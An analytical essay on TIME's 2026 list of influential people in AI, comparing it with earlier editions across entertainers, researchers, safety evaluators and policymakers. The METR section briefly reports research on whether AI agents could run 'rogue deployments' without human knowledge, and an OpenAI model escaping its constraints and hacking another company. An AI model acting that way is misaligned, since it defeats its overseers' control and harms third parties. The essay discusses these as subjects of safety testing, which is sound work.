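Affleck is on the list for founding an AI company, so he is a poor example for the critics. In an account that Netflix published, he wrote that he watched early uses of AI in film production in 2022 and found that the models fell short of what filmmakers needed. He founded InterPositive that year. Its software lets filmmakers build a model from scenes they have already shot and use it for tedious work on the same film. His examples include removing stunt wires, changing the lighting and creating a shot that the crew missed (Michigan Public, 2026).

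Netflix bought the company in March 2026 and made Affleck a senior adviser. Netflix didn't disclose the price, but TIME's *Ben Affleck* (2026) cites a report of $587 million. Affleck has also joined the Creators Coalition on AI, which wants shared standards to protect people in creative work. He no longer owns the tools, and his influence will depend on how widely Netflix uses them. But he has at least as good a claim to be an Innovator as several founders whose inclusion drew no complaints.

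Coerte Voorhees, another Innovator, wrote and directed *As Deep as the Grave*, which features an AI-generated version of the actor Val Kilmer. Voorhees had cast Kilmer years earlier, but Kilmer became too ill to work and died in 2025. Voorhees acknowledged some people might find the decision controversial and said Kilmer had wanted it. The film matters mainly as a precedent. Other producers will probably try the same thing if audiences and actors' families accept it, but it is too early to tell from one film.

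TIME listed Hilton as an "Advocate against deepfakes", not as an entertainer. More than two decades ago, a former boyfriend published an intimate video of her without her consent, and she had little legal recourse. TIME's *Paris Hilton* (2026) describes her lobbying Congress for bills such as the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of explicit AI-made images sue the people responsible. In May 2026 she and the journalist Laurie Segall premiered *Searching for Mr. Deepfakes*, a 14-part TikTok series about Segall's investigation into the anonymous operator of a notorious site for such images.

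Hilton's effect on policy is uncertain because TIME doesn't credit her with getting a law passed. But in 2024 the editors named the teenage campaigner Francesca Mani, so their interest in the subject doesn't depend on fame.

Hank Green is the clearest case of someone whose influence is his audience. Riccardi (2026), in *Hank Green*, credits him with explaining AI to his 3.2 million YouTube subscribers. He has covered whether AI is a financial bubble, how much water it uses and the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient increases its total use. Green also published a policy on his own AI use after viewers asked about its role in his videos. He told them that the dopamine he got from chatbots was "not healthy for me or good for the world", and that he might hire people to help with writing and research or make fewer videos.

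### Entertainers on the earlier lists

TIME has named celebrities since its first list, which probably had the most artists and entertainers. The critics' focus on Hilton and Affleck could obscure this. The table gives the full range for the first two editions, but only the people known so far for the other two.

| Edition | Artists, entertainers and media figures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10–11 | Ted Chiang, Charlie Brooker, Grimes, Holly Herndon, Lilly Wachowski |
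| 2024 | 6–8 | Scarlett Johansson, Anil Kapoor, Marques Brownlee, Willonius Hatcher |
| 2025 | 2–3 among 59 known names | Refik Anadol, Rick Rubin, Natasha Lyonne |
| 2026 | 3–4 among 65 known names | Ben Affleck, Coerte Voorhees, Hank Green |

The upper figure for 2025 includes Lyonne, whom TIME listed as a company co-founder, and the upper figure for 2026 includes the writer Andy Masley. Hilton and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt count as campaigners because of the roles TIME printed. Including them as famous entertainers would raise the 2026 count to five or six. To match 2023, at least four of the 35 missing names would then have to fall in the same category.

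The kind of artist on the list has changed more clearly. Most of the artists in 2023 used AI in their work or wrote about it. Herndon made music with AI, and Brooker created the television series *Black Mirror*. In 2024, Johansson and the Indian actor Kapoor represented performers who wanted control over their likeness. Kapoor had won a court order in Delhi against unauthorized use of his likeness, including in AI-generated images.

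Lyonne, an actor who helped found the AI film company Asteria, is the closest predecessor to Affleck. In *Actress Natasha Lyonne dropped out of NYU and watched movies instead*, Gerut (2025) presented her as helping to shape the future of AI. TIME gave her one of four in-depth features with the 2025 list, and TIME (2025) credits Anadol, who makes art from large collections of data, with the cover illustration. Rubin, a music producer, had worked with Anthropic on *The Way of Code*, a book about programming with AI. An objection to naming people from entertainment would apply to every edition, and most of all to 2023.

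### Two meanings of "influential"

Gizmodo calls companies like Nvidia, AMD and TSMC "the real power brokers in AI", treating influence as control over what gets built. Green instead influences what the public thinks. The State of AI contrasts Liang Mong Song of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, whose decisions limit which chips China can make, with Hilton, who can get an enormous number of people to listen to her. The commentary objects that a single list hides this difference.

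TIME has always listed both people who control the AI industry and people who don't. Sam Jacobs described the first list as a map of power centers, which suggests control. But *TIME magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (Princeton University, 2023) includes Arvind Narayanan, a professor, and Sayash Kapoor, a graduate student, neither of whom controlled any part of the industry. TIME (2024) said the list's purpose was to put people like Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, "in dialogue" with critics like the privacy advocate Meredith Whittaker. TIME's 2025 letter put more weight on control, and named Masayoshi Son, Altman and Musk among the people deciding how to spend historic amounts of money.

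For 2026, TIME aimed to name people who both represent the year's storylines and influence them, which are two different tests. Parker represents the story of AI's energy use well, but others have much more influence over how it turns out.

The strongest argument for a mixed list is that control over AI depends partly on what the public will accept. Voters affect which laws pass and whether companies can build data centers nearby, and customers decide which products survive. Johansson's dispute with OpenAI shows how quickly a celebrity's reach can turn into control over a product. A list based only on control would also name mostly the same executives every year and leave out almost everyone who has to live with their decisions.

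The best argument against it is that a chipmaker's output and a YouTuber's audience can't be measured on a common scale. TIME can justify Liang by one standard and Green by the other, so no choice or omission ever counts as a mistake. Judging people by reach also tends to favor those who were already famous. For example, Segall did the investigating for the deepfake series, and much of what Hilton added was her audience.

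A magazine has good reasons to mix the two, but it should tell readers which kind of influence earned each person a place. TIME could do this by using its four headings consistently. It currently lists Affleck with the head of Micron under Innovators, and Parker with Green under Thinkers.

The mixture doesn't explain Huang's absence, though, because he has both kinds of influence. He runs the industry's most important supplier, and he was famous enough that prediction markets made him a leading contender for Person of the Year on his own, according to Catalini.

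### Is TIME moving away from suppliers of computing power?

TIME doesn't seem to have explained why it left Huang out. Tom's Hardware and Gizmodo both cite Jacobs's letter introducing the list, but neither reports a reason.

Вильтовский points out that Huang, Zuckerberg, Son and Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree are all missing, and concludes that the emphasis has moved from suppliers of computing power to developers of applications and "ecosystems".

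Only Huang clearly fits this description. Zuckerberg's company buys huge amounts of computing power to build and run its own models. Son is an investor, although some of SoftBank's money goes into data centers. Wang makes robots, and TIME named the head of another Chinese robot maker, Deng Taihua of AgiBot, in 2026.

The first half of the claim also conflicts with the growing number of infrastructure executives on the list. Вильтовский himself names one of them, Larry Ellison of Oracle, among the most notable people of 2026. The claim about application developers is more accurate, though they have mostly replaced artists.

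The four absences also look less significant given how many other people are missing. Only three of the 24 Leaders of 2025 (Altman, Amodei and Musk) are among the known names for 2026, so one could pick four absences to support almost any theory. The missing Leaders and Innovators include the heads of Reddit, Qualcomm and DeepSeek, who have little in common.

A likelier explanation is that TIME tends to rotate the people it lists from a company. For Amazon, it listed Matt Garman in 2026 in place of Andy Jassy, and for Huawei, it replaced the founder with He Tingbo, who runs the company's chip design arm. Replacing Huang with Parker fits this pattern, except that Garman and He Tingbo run businesses central to their companies' role in AI and Parker doesn't. Rotation can't be the whole explanation, because TIME kept Altman for a fourth year. The editors haven't said why they left Huang out.

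## Researchers, safety specialists and evaluators

TIME drops most honorees after one appearance, but in 2026 it brought back Yann LeCun, Fei-Fei Li, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, four of the best-known people in AI research. Each now works at a company they co-founded.

Researchers advance AI, while safety and evaluation specialists reduce its risks or test what it can do. The two groups overlap, so adding their counts would count some people twice, including Jan Leike, who studies how to make AI systems behave as intended.

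TIME's profiles show that Beth Barnes of the testing group METR, Sanmi Koyejo of the security company Virtue AI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory are also on the 2026 list. TIME's *Fei-Fei Li* (2026) confirms that Li is too. With Josh Parker of Nvidia, they bring the number of known names to 70 of the 100. The other 30 are all Shapers or Thinkers, the categories where TIME has put most of its scientists and nearly all of its safety specialists, so any 2026 count of either group is a minimum.

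### Scientists in universities and companies

The list had fewer researchers in 2024 than in 2023 because it included fewer from universities. The number of company scientists stayed about the same, at nine or ten in 2023 and between eight and twelve in 2024. The company scientists in 2023 included LeCun at Meta, Sutskever at OpenAI and three people from Google DeepMind. In 2024 they included John Jumper, who led DeepMind's work on predicting the shapes of proteins, and Sara Hooker, who ran research at Cohere.

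University scientists made a partial comeback in 2025. That list had at least seven people with university posts:

- Li, who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centered AI
- Priya Donti, Cynthia Breazeal and Regina Barzilay of MIT, all named by MIT RAISE
- Mitesh Khapra of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras
- Yejin Choi of Stanford, whom World Economic Forum's *Yejin Choi* describes as an honoree in both 2023 and 2025
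- Anton Korinek, an economist who studies how AI will affect growth and work, according to University of Virginia's *UVA professor named to list of most influential people in AI*

In 2026, Anandkumar is still the only one TIME lists with a university job. Koyejo and Li also have posts at Stanford, but TIME lists both as company founders. Part of the apparent decline in academics therefore comes from TIME listing professors who start companies under those companies.

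Li's entries show this. TIME called her a Stanford professor in 2023 and added her World Labs job in 2025. For 2026, 智东西's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, lists her as co-founder and chief executive of World Labs. The table gives the five researchers' jobs in the three editions where all five are accounted for.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
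| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | not on the list | Co-founder and executive chairman, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs |
| Fei-Fei Li | Professor, Stanford | not on the list | Co-founder and CEO, World Labs |
| Mira Murati | not on the list | Chief technology officer, OpenAI | Co-founder and CEO, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist, OpenAI | Co-founder, Safe Superintelligence | Co-founder and chief scientist, Safe Superintelligence |
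| Anima Anandkumar | not on the list | not on the list | Professor, Caltech |

At least seven researchers on the 2026 list helped found the company TIME lists them with. They are LeCun, Li, Sutskever, Koyejo, Suchi Saria of Bayesian Health, and Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, who worked on AI for chip design at Google before they started Ricursive Intelligence. Including Murati and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI would bring the total to nine. Murati's background is more in engineering and management than in science, but 澎湃新闻's *《时代》2026年度AI百大人物* (2026) quotes TIME as calling Yang a researcher. Only five known researchers work for an organization they didn't found: Anandkumar, Zhou, Mark Chen of OpenAI, Joëlle Pineau of Cohere and Alessandra Sala of Shutterstock.

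The first list, in 2023, already included scientists who had founded companies. Two of them, Aidan Gomez of Cohere and Noam Shazeer of Character.AI, had helped write the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Now people TIME once listed as professors or as chief scientists of large companies also have companies of their own.

### LeCun's departure from Meta

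LeCun built Meta's Fundamental AI Research (FAIR) laboratory. In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its 28-year-old chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division. LeCun, who had reported to Meta's chief product officer, now had to report to Wang. According to Fortune (2025), the change reflected a deeper disagreement over strategy, because Mark Zuckerberg wanted to release products quickly.

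LeCun told TIME (2026) that Zuckerberg called him on a Sunday in November 2025, after word got out that LeCun was leaving, and urged him to stay. He said Zuckerberg wished him luck in finding investors and in making something the market would take seriously. LeCun announced Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs the next month. By March 2026 the company had raised $1.03 billion, one of the largest first funding rounds ever.

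Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the Paris company's value at $3.5 billion before the new money, when it was less than three months old. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and the investment office of Jeff Bezos, who is a Leader on the 2026 list. The funding settles the part about money, but nobody can yet judge whether Zuckerberg was right about the product. Only LeCun has described the call, so its tone may have been friendlier than it sounds.

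### The bet on world models

LeCun's company is based on a scientific claim that most of the industry rejects, that scaling up large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. These models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and the leading companies expect that bigger models with more training will eventually match human intelligence. LeCun wants to build "world models", which learn how physical situations change and how a given action would affect them. A robot with a good world model could compare several possible movements before making one. Smith (2025) describes the planned systems as understanding physics and having persistent memory.

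Li is pursuing a related idea at World Labs, which she founded in 2024 to give AI a sense of space. Its first product, Marble, came out in November 2025 and turns a text prompt, pictures or video into a virtual world that resembles a video game. 智东西's summary of her entry describes Marble as better suited to demonstrations than to large-scale production. Li and LeCun, two of the field's most famous scientists, are therefore both pursuing the idea that AI needs to learn about space and physical objects, although Li hasn't necessarily gone as far as LeCun in dismissing language models.

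The 2026 list also includes Chen, who runs OpenAI's research and is one of the people LeCun disagrees with most. Their views on where language models lead are incompatible. Chen estimates that OpenAI is 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. 智东西 reports this figure, citing TIME's feature on OpenAI. There is no agreed way to measure that distance, so the estimate mostly reflects Chen's confidence.

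The evidence since 2023 favors Chen's side. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long those tasks would take a person. Booth (2026), in TIME's profile of Barnes, reports that this length has doubled every four to seven months. If language models were a dead end, signs of it should have started to appear in measurements like these. LeCun's best reply is that METR tests software tasks, where language models are strongest, while he expects world models to matter most for robots, self-driving cars and medicine. Even if he is right about those fields, he could still be wrong that language models are a dead end.

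TIME's profile emphasizes LeCun's record as a contrarian. He championed neural networks in the 1980s, when most researchers dismissed them, and shared the 2018 Turing Award after they became the basis of modern AI. That record is a good reason to consider his views, but it is little evidence that he is right this time.

### Murati, Sutskever and Anandkumar

Murati and Sutskever are harder to place, because both left OpenAI in 2024 and neither has released anything that competes with ChatGPT. The first product from Murati's Thinking Machines Lab was Tinker, a service that lets researchers adapt existing models. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence said at its launch that it would sell nothing until it had built a safe AI far more capable than people. If that is still the plan, his influence in 2026 comes from his past work and whatever the company is doing in private. TIME could defend naming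 him for what he may do in the future, but it is hard to point to much that he changed in the past year.

Anandkumar made the list for helping develop neural operators, which other scientists can use. These models learn to simulate physical processes such as weather much faster than conventional software. TIME listed her as an Innovator alongside company founders. LeCun and Sutskever, who both run research companies, appear under the broader Shapers and Thinkers categories, so TIME hasn't sorted its scientists by whether they make products.

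### Who the safety specialists were

The table groups the known safety and evaluation specialists from each edition by where they worked. An asterisk marks people whose main work isn't clearly safety or testing, so they count only toward the upper figure. Scientists such as Leike and Koyejo, whose main work clearly is safety or testing, have no asterisk.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
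| Governments and official bodies | Ian Hogarth, Elham Tabassi | Elizabeth Kelly, Geoffrey Irving, Jade Leung, Matt Clifford | none known | Arvind Raman, Zhou Bowen* |
| Companies | Jan Leike | Leike, Chris Olah*, Amanda Askell*, Ilya Sutskever* | Joanne Jang*, Navrina Singh* | Sanmi Koyejo, Jack Clark*, Sutskever* |
| Independent organizations and individuals | Dan Hendrycks, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Max Tegmark*, Jess Whittlestone*, Rumman Chowdhury* | Beth Barnes, Katja Grace, Daniel Kokotajlo*, Helen Toner* | Stuart Russell | Barnes |
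| Total | 6–9 | 7–12 | 1–3 of 61 known names | 3–6 of 70 known names |

The table omits Yoshua Bengio because TIME listed him in 2023 and 2024 as head of the Montreal institute Mila, so he counts as a researcher. But he spends much of his time on AI's dangers and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarizes the evidence for governments. Geoffrey Hinton was a similar case in 2023. TIME listed him as an emeritus professor, but he had left Google that May to speak freely about the risks. Counting both men would raise the 2023 range to between eight and eleven.

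In 2023 most of the group worked outside companies and governments, and several were known mainly for warning about AI's dangers. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called in TIME for an international halt to training the largest models. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had organized an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

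Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release. Leike co-led an OpenAI team looking for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. Chowdhury's nonprofit, Humane Intelligence, helped run a public event where thousands of people tried to make chatbots misbehave. Whittlestone advised on policy at a British think tank.

The 2024 group was larger and split evenly, with four people in governments, four in companies and four outside both. Three of the company specialists worked at Anthropic. Leike had moved there from OpenAI, where, he said, products had come to matter more than safety. Olah led research into what the internal parts of a neural network compute. Askell, a philosopher by training, shaped the character of Anthropic's model, Claude.

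Kokotajlo and Toner were on the list largely because they had clashed with OpenAI. Kokotajlo had quit and refused to promise not to criticize the company, though he risked losing his shares. Toner was one of the board members who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a decision reversed within days. Grace's group, AI Impacts, had surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and the typical respondent saw about a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

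Russell, Jang of OpenAI and Singh are the only possible specialists among the known 2025 names. Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and his International Association for Safe and Ethical AI brings researchers and policymakers together. Singh's company, Credo AI, sells software that helps businesses keep their AI systems within rules and policies. Because 39 names are missing, we can infer almost nothing about TIME's priorities that year from this small group.

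### Barnes, Koyejo and Clark in 2026

Of the safety specialists known to be on the 2026 list, Barnes most resembles the independent figures of the first list. She is the only person from the 2024 group who still works at a nonprofit and is known to have been named again. She left OpenAI in 2022 and built METR, at first inside Christiano's center, to track what AI systems can do.

METR is best known for its chart of task lengths. Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI models on the same tasks, and find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. If the trend continues, AI systems will be able by 2030 to do tasks that take a person a month. Executives, investors and people who fear AI all cite the chart. Critics say that it covers only software engineering and that many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. But METR's own 2025 study found that AI coding assistants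 slowed experienced programmers down. Barnes told Booth that the findings conflict less than they seem to, because people can overrate today's AI and still underestimate the long-term trend.

The group's more direct influence comes from its access to unreleased models. In March 2026 METR asked leading companies for non-public information and placed a staff member inside Anthropic. It wanted to know whether AI agents could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that current models might already manage small or temporary ones. Soon afterward an OpenAI model escaped its constraints and hacked another company, and OpenAI is now working with METR to investigate. METR has also publicly criticized the companies that give it access, including in a review of an Anthropic risk report. But it has no power to demand that access, so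 its work depends on their continued cooperation.

Koyejo has moved in the opposite direction. Meta hired him and his Virtue AI co-founders, Dawn Song and Bo Li, in June to work on security, according to his TIME profile (Khalid, 2026). He will also help shape FAIR, the laboratory LeCun left, which Meta had cut heavily the previous fall. At Stanford he directs a laboratory that studies how to measure AI systems properly. He argues that a good score on a coding benchmark may not predict how a model will do in a hospital or a school district. He wants evaluations to come with a margin of error and a record of predicting real results, as medical tests do.

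Koyejo's move to Meta could limit his independence, because the company can decide what he publishes. It can also give him models, data and computing power that a university can't afford, and his advice may reach the engineers who can act on it. Whether the move is worthwhile depends on terms that haven't been made public.

Clark counts as a safety specialist only on a broad definition, because his work is closer to explaining AI's risks to governments and the public than to testing models. He co-founded Anthropic and was its head of policy when TIME first listed him in 2023. He is now its head of public benefit, according to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a page from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. He is also a member of ITU's AI commission. A former technology journalist, he writes Import AI, a newsletter with more than 100,000 readers.

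### What government testers could do

TIME has named people from official testing bodies since 2023, and none of those bodies has had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce when the first list came out. The government had given it £100 million to study the most advanced models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised it early access, but it was only months old and had no legal right to access any models. Tabassi's employer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was even less involved with individual models. She had led its work on a voluntary framework, published in January 2023, to help organizations find and manage the risks of their AI systems.

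By September 2024 both countries had institutes that tested models, though they still needed developers' consent. Britain had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and TIME named three people from it: Irving, its research director; Leung, its chief technology officer; and Clifford, the vice-chair of its advisory board. The institute could run its own tests before and after a model's release and tell the developer what it found. It had also published its testing software for anyone to use.

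Kelly ran the American equivalent, which was part of NIST. A week before the list came out, her institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. NIST (2024) reports that TIME also recognized her as one of the lead drafters of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

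Raman, a Trump appointee who also directs NIST, holds the corresponding job in 2026. The US AI Safety Institute is now called CAISI and has a different aim. According to TIME's profile of Raman (Perrigo, 2026), CAISI develops tests of what leading models can do and how dangerous they are, then shares the results with the rest of the government. In early August the White House finalized a voluntary framework that asks companies to submit models for testing before release, but it hasn't published the details. More secretive national security agencies will do some of the testing.

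Raman told Perrigo that CAISI is "not regulatory by any means" and that its purpose is to help the industry. Its legal position is therefore much the same as it was under Kelly, except that the reporting requirement is gone. Under Kelly, the purpose of the testing was safety, which was in the institute's name and mandate, but Raman presents CAISI as a way to help companies move faster.

That could weaken the tests if staff avoid results that would slow down a launch. It could also make companies more willing to cooperate, and the administration, worried about AI's hacking abilities, has asked for more models than before. Without the framework's details, it isn't possible to tell which effect is stronger. TIME listed Raman as a Leader, a more prominent heading than his predecessors received. Hogarth, Tabassi, Kelly, Leung and Clifford were Shapers, and Irving was a Thinker.

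No one from the British institute is among the known names for 2026, though the 30 missing names could include someone. The institute still operates, now as the AI Security Institute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine of its staff in the secretariat, alongside people from Bengio's Mila.

### Zhou Bowen's shared tests

Zhou is the first person known to be on the list mainly for safety testing in China. He directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that also builds models, so he counts as a researcher too. Since March 2026 he has chaired a working group on frontier AI risks at TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. According to TIME (2026), the post gives him a central role in deciding how to measure such risks before they become crises.

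China began official testing later than Britain or the United States. In February 2025, it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart to their safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who began worrying about AI in the late 2010s. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the first Chinese scientists to speak publicly about extreme risks, was on the 2023 list as a Thinker.

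Zhou's laboratory had already tried the kind of measurement he now wants to standardize. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) assessed models from several countries in seven areas of risk and sorted the results into three zones. Green means ordinary monitoring is enough, yellow means stronger safeguards and controlled release are needed, and red means developers should suspend work on the model or its release. They found no model in the red zone. Their underlying principle, the AI-45° Law, is that safety should improve as fast as capability, which would appear as a 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other.

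In an official magazine of China's internet regulator, he bluntly criticized Chinese companies for building models first and adding safeguards later, and argued that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought, as Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports. He was more reassuring to TIME, insisting that safety is "not a brake on AI innovation". But the red zone in his laboratory's own framework is a brake, and has to be one to be useful. He probably wants to persuade companies and officials to accept testing at all, just as Raman does.

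Zhou's most practical proposal is that China and the United States share testing methods and promptly report incidents to each other, even if their laws differ. This would commit them to much less than a treaty would, but each side would still have to believe the other's reports, and companies in both countries would have commercial reasons not to disclose their worst incidents. His standards could shape how Chinese companies test their models even if no American body uses them.

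### Would a smaller group mean less influence?

The safety group on the 2026 list may not be smaller than in 2024. It would reach the lower end of the 2024 range if only one to four of the 30 missing names were specialists. The move away from independent organizations is clearer. They supplied up to six of nine specialists in 2023 and four of twelve in 2024, but only Barnes among up to six known in 2026. Most of that change had happened by 2024, when governments had set up testing institutes and Anthropic had become a major employer of safety researchers. Tabassi has moved the other way, leaving NIST for the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

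Even a real fall in numbers would be weak evidence. Only one of the nine specialists on the 2023 list, Leike, returned in 2024, which is about the usual return rate for the whole list. The others kept working. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international document on AI safety research, names Hendrycks and Tabassi alongside people from OpenAI, Anthropic, the British institute and Zhou's laboratory.

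TIME also mentions safety organizations in other honorees' entries. According to 智东西's summary, its profile of Elon Musk notes that the Future of Life Institute gave his AI company a C+ and ranked it seventh of nine developers. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, isn't among the known 2026 honorees.

Executives have warned about AI from the start, so warnings from powerful people today do not by themselves show that specialists matter less. Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all signed Hendrycks's extinction statement in May 2023, months before TIME put them on its first list. The State of AI nonetheless contrasts the worried researchers of 2023 with critics who now have a Senate seat, a union federation or a newspaper behind them, and quotes Bernie Sanders on stopping superintelligence.

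Executives and senators can warn about AI, but finding out whether a particular model can escape its operators' control requires testing. Sanders can push for a law and Amodei can delay a product, but both need people like Barnes and Raman's staff to run the tests. Executives also have an interest in the results, since a dangerous model can sound powerful to investors and a safe one is easier to sell.

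For that reason, specialists' access to models is a better guide to their influence than how many of them appear on a magazine list. By that measure, Barnes has more influence than she did in 2024, because METR has worked inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has asked for its help after a serious incident. But both companies can withdraw that access at any time.

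## Politicians, labor leaders and campaigners

Tests can show that a model is dangerous, but companies usually change what they do only when a law, a court ruling or a union contract forces them to. TIME has named people who pursue each of these since the first edition, which Jacobs introduced as a list of policymakers and artists as well as executives.

The table groups politicians, officials and union leaders by what their jobs allowed them to do. It includes only the names known from each edition. People marked with an asterisk fit another occupational group equally well, so they count only toward the upper figure. TIME's profiles add Senator Chris Murphy, the journalist Karen Hao and the Harvard computer scientist Latanya Sweeney to the 2025 names, bringing that year's known total to at least 64.

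| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers and regulators who could make or enforce rules | Margrethe Vestager, Audrey Tang | Gina Raimondo, Lina Khan, Zhuang Rongwen, Thierry Breton, Ashwini Vaishnaw, Sarah Cardell | Henna Virkkunen | none known |
| Legislators | Anna Eshoo, Ted Lieu | Martin Heinrich, Scott Wiener | Chris Murphy | Bernie Sanders |
| Other officials | Omar Al Olama, Alondra Nelson* | Amandeep Singh Gill, Arati Prabhakar, Faisal Al Bannai, Endang Aminudin Aziz, Yasir Al-Rumayyan*, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed* | David Sacks, Clara Chappaz | Doreen Bogdan-Martin |
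| All politicians and officials | 5–6 | 12–14 | 4 known | 2 known |
| Union leaders | Richard Mathenge | Becky Pringle, Meredith Stiehm, Mophat Okinyi, Kauna Malgwi | none known | Liz Shuler |

The 2026 list probably has fewer politicians and officials than the 2024 list. To match 2024, at least ten of the 30 missing names would have to be politicians or officials. In 2024 they held at most 11 of the 60 places under Shapers and Thinkers, and at that rate they would account for five or six of the missing names. The 2025 list could have come closer to the 2024 number, since more of its names are missing.

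### The regulators of 2024

Six of the officials on the 2024 list could directly change what AI companies were allowed to do. Zhuang had the most control over the models themselves. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to register public chatbots and similar services with his agency and pass a security assessment.

Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, oversaw the rules on which AI chips companies could sell to China, as well as $39 billion in grants for chip factories. Khan's Federal Trade Commission could investigate and sue companies. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their investments and partnerships. Cardell ran Britain's competition authority, which can block mergers.

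Breton helped steer the European Union's AI Act, which took effect a month before the list came out. He resigned from the European Commission 11 days after TIME named him. Khan and Raimondo left office the following January, when the US administration changed.

In March 2024, India's technology ministry, led by Vaishnaw, told companies to get permission before releasing AI models that they hadn't fully tested. The ministry dropped the requirement about two weeks later, after startup founders and investors objected.

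TIME named Wiener, a California state senator, just after the legislature passed his safety bill for the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it later that month. A year afterward, Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Wiener therefore got further with legislation than any member of Congress on the four lists is known to have.

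The politicians of 2023 had fewer AI rules to enforce. Vestager was a senior European commissioner while the AI Act was still under negotiation. Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, was better known for asking the public what rules it wanted, and worked on this with the Collective Intelligence Project, whose founders TIME named in 2024. Al Olama had been the world's first minister for AI since 2017, but his job was more to help the United Arab Emirates adopt AI than to restrict it. Eshoo and Lieu, both members of the US House of Representatives, had proposed shared computing power for researchers and a national commission on AI, respectively. Neither proposal had become law when the 2024 list came out.

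Of the four known from 2025, Virkkunen had the clearest authority. As the commissioner in charge of technology, she oversaw the AI Act's first obligations for general-purpose models, which began that August. The Commission's power to fine companies for breaking them was due to start in August 2026, the month the 2026 list came out. Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, couldn't issue rules himself, but he helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and had influence with the president. Chappaz, France's minister for AI, helped prepare the international summit in Paris in February 2025.

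TIME picks different people from the same public institution in different years, much as it does with companies. The European Commission had Vestager in 2023, Breton in 2024 and Virkkunen in 2025. The US Senate had Heinrich in 2024, Murphy in 2025 and Sanders in 2026. Sanders's inclusion therefore doesn't by itself show that senators have become more influential.

### Sanders's campaign against superintelligence

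Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, told TIME, "I think we have to stop the development of superintelligence." The State of AI cited this sentence as a sign of how much the list's critics had changed. Sanders had been making the argument for months. *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, released by his Senate office in May 2026, defines superintelligence as a mind smarter than any human that could operate beyond human control. Sanders wanted President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to work toward a treaty banning it. He also asked them to let scientists from both countries share technical information and agree on which AI behavior is too dangerous to allow.

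In August Bernie Sanders turned to the companies, writing to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to ask them to pause. His letter, published by his Senate office, quoted their own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its safety procedures. Meta had said in 2025 that it would stop developing a model if it couldn't reduce the model's critical risks, and OpenAI had made a similar promise.

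These promises make it hard for the companies to dismiss a pause as absurd. But each promise applies only once a model crosses a certain threshold, and the companies do most of the judging of whether one has, so a company can always answer that its models haven't crossed it yet.

A week after the list came out, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligent AI, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office. It would also pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician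 to propose an outright ban and notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day.

The pause looks easier to enforce than the ban. A regulator can find out whether a company is training a larger model, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, and a company could insist until quite late that its system didn't qualify. Either measure would need a majority in both chambers and probably Trump's signature, and his administration has so far preferred voluntary testing. Both seem very unlikely to become law soon.

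When TIME chose him, Sanders had only his arguments, his following and one vote in a Republican-controlled Senate. He could make other politicians take a position on superintelligence, but he lacked Khan's legal power to make Microsoft answer questions.

### Bogdan-Martin and the United Nations

Bogdan-Martin's power is even less direct. She runs the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency through which governments share out radio frequencies and agree on technical standards. The Express Tribune says her work partly aims to close the global digital divide and let more people take part in developing AI.

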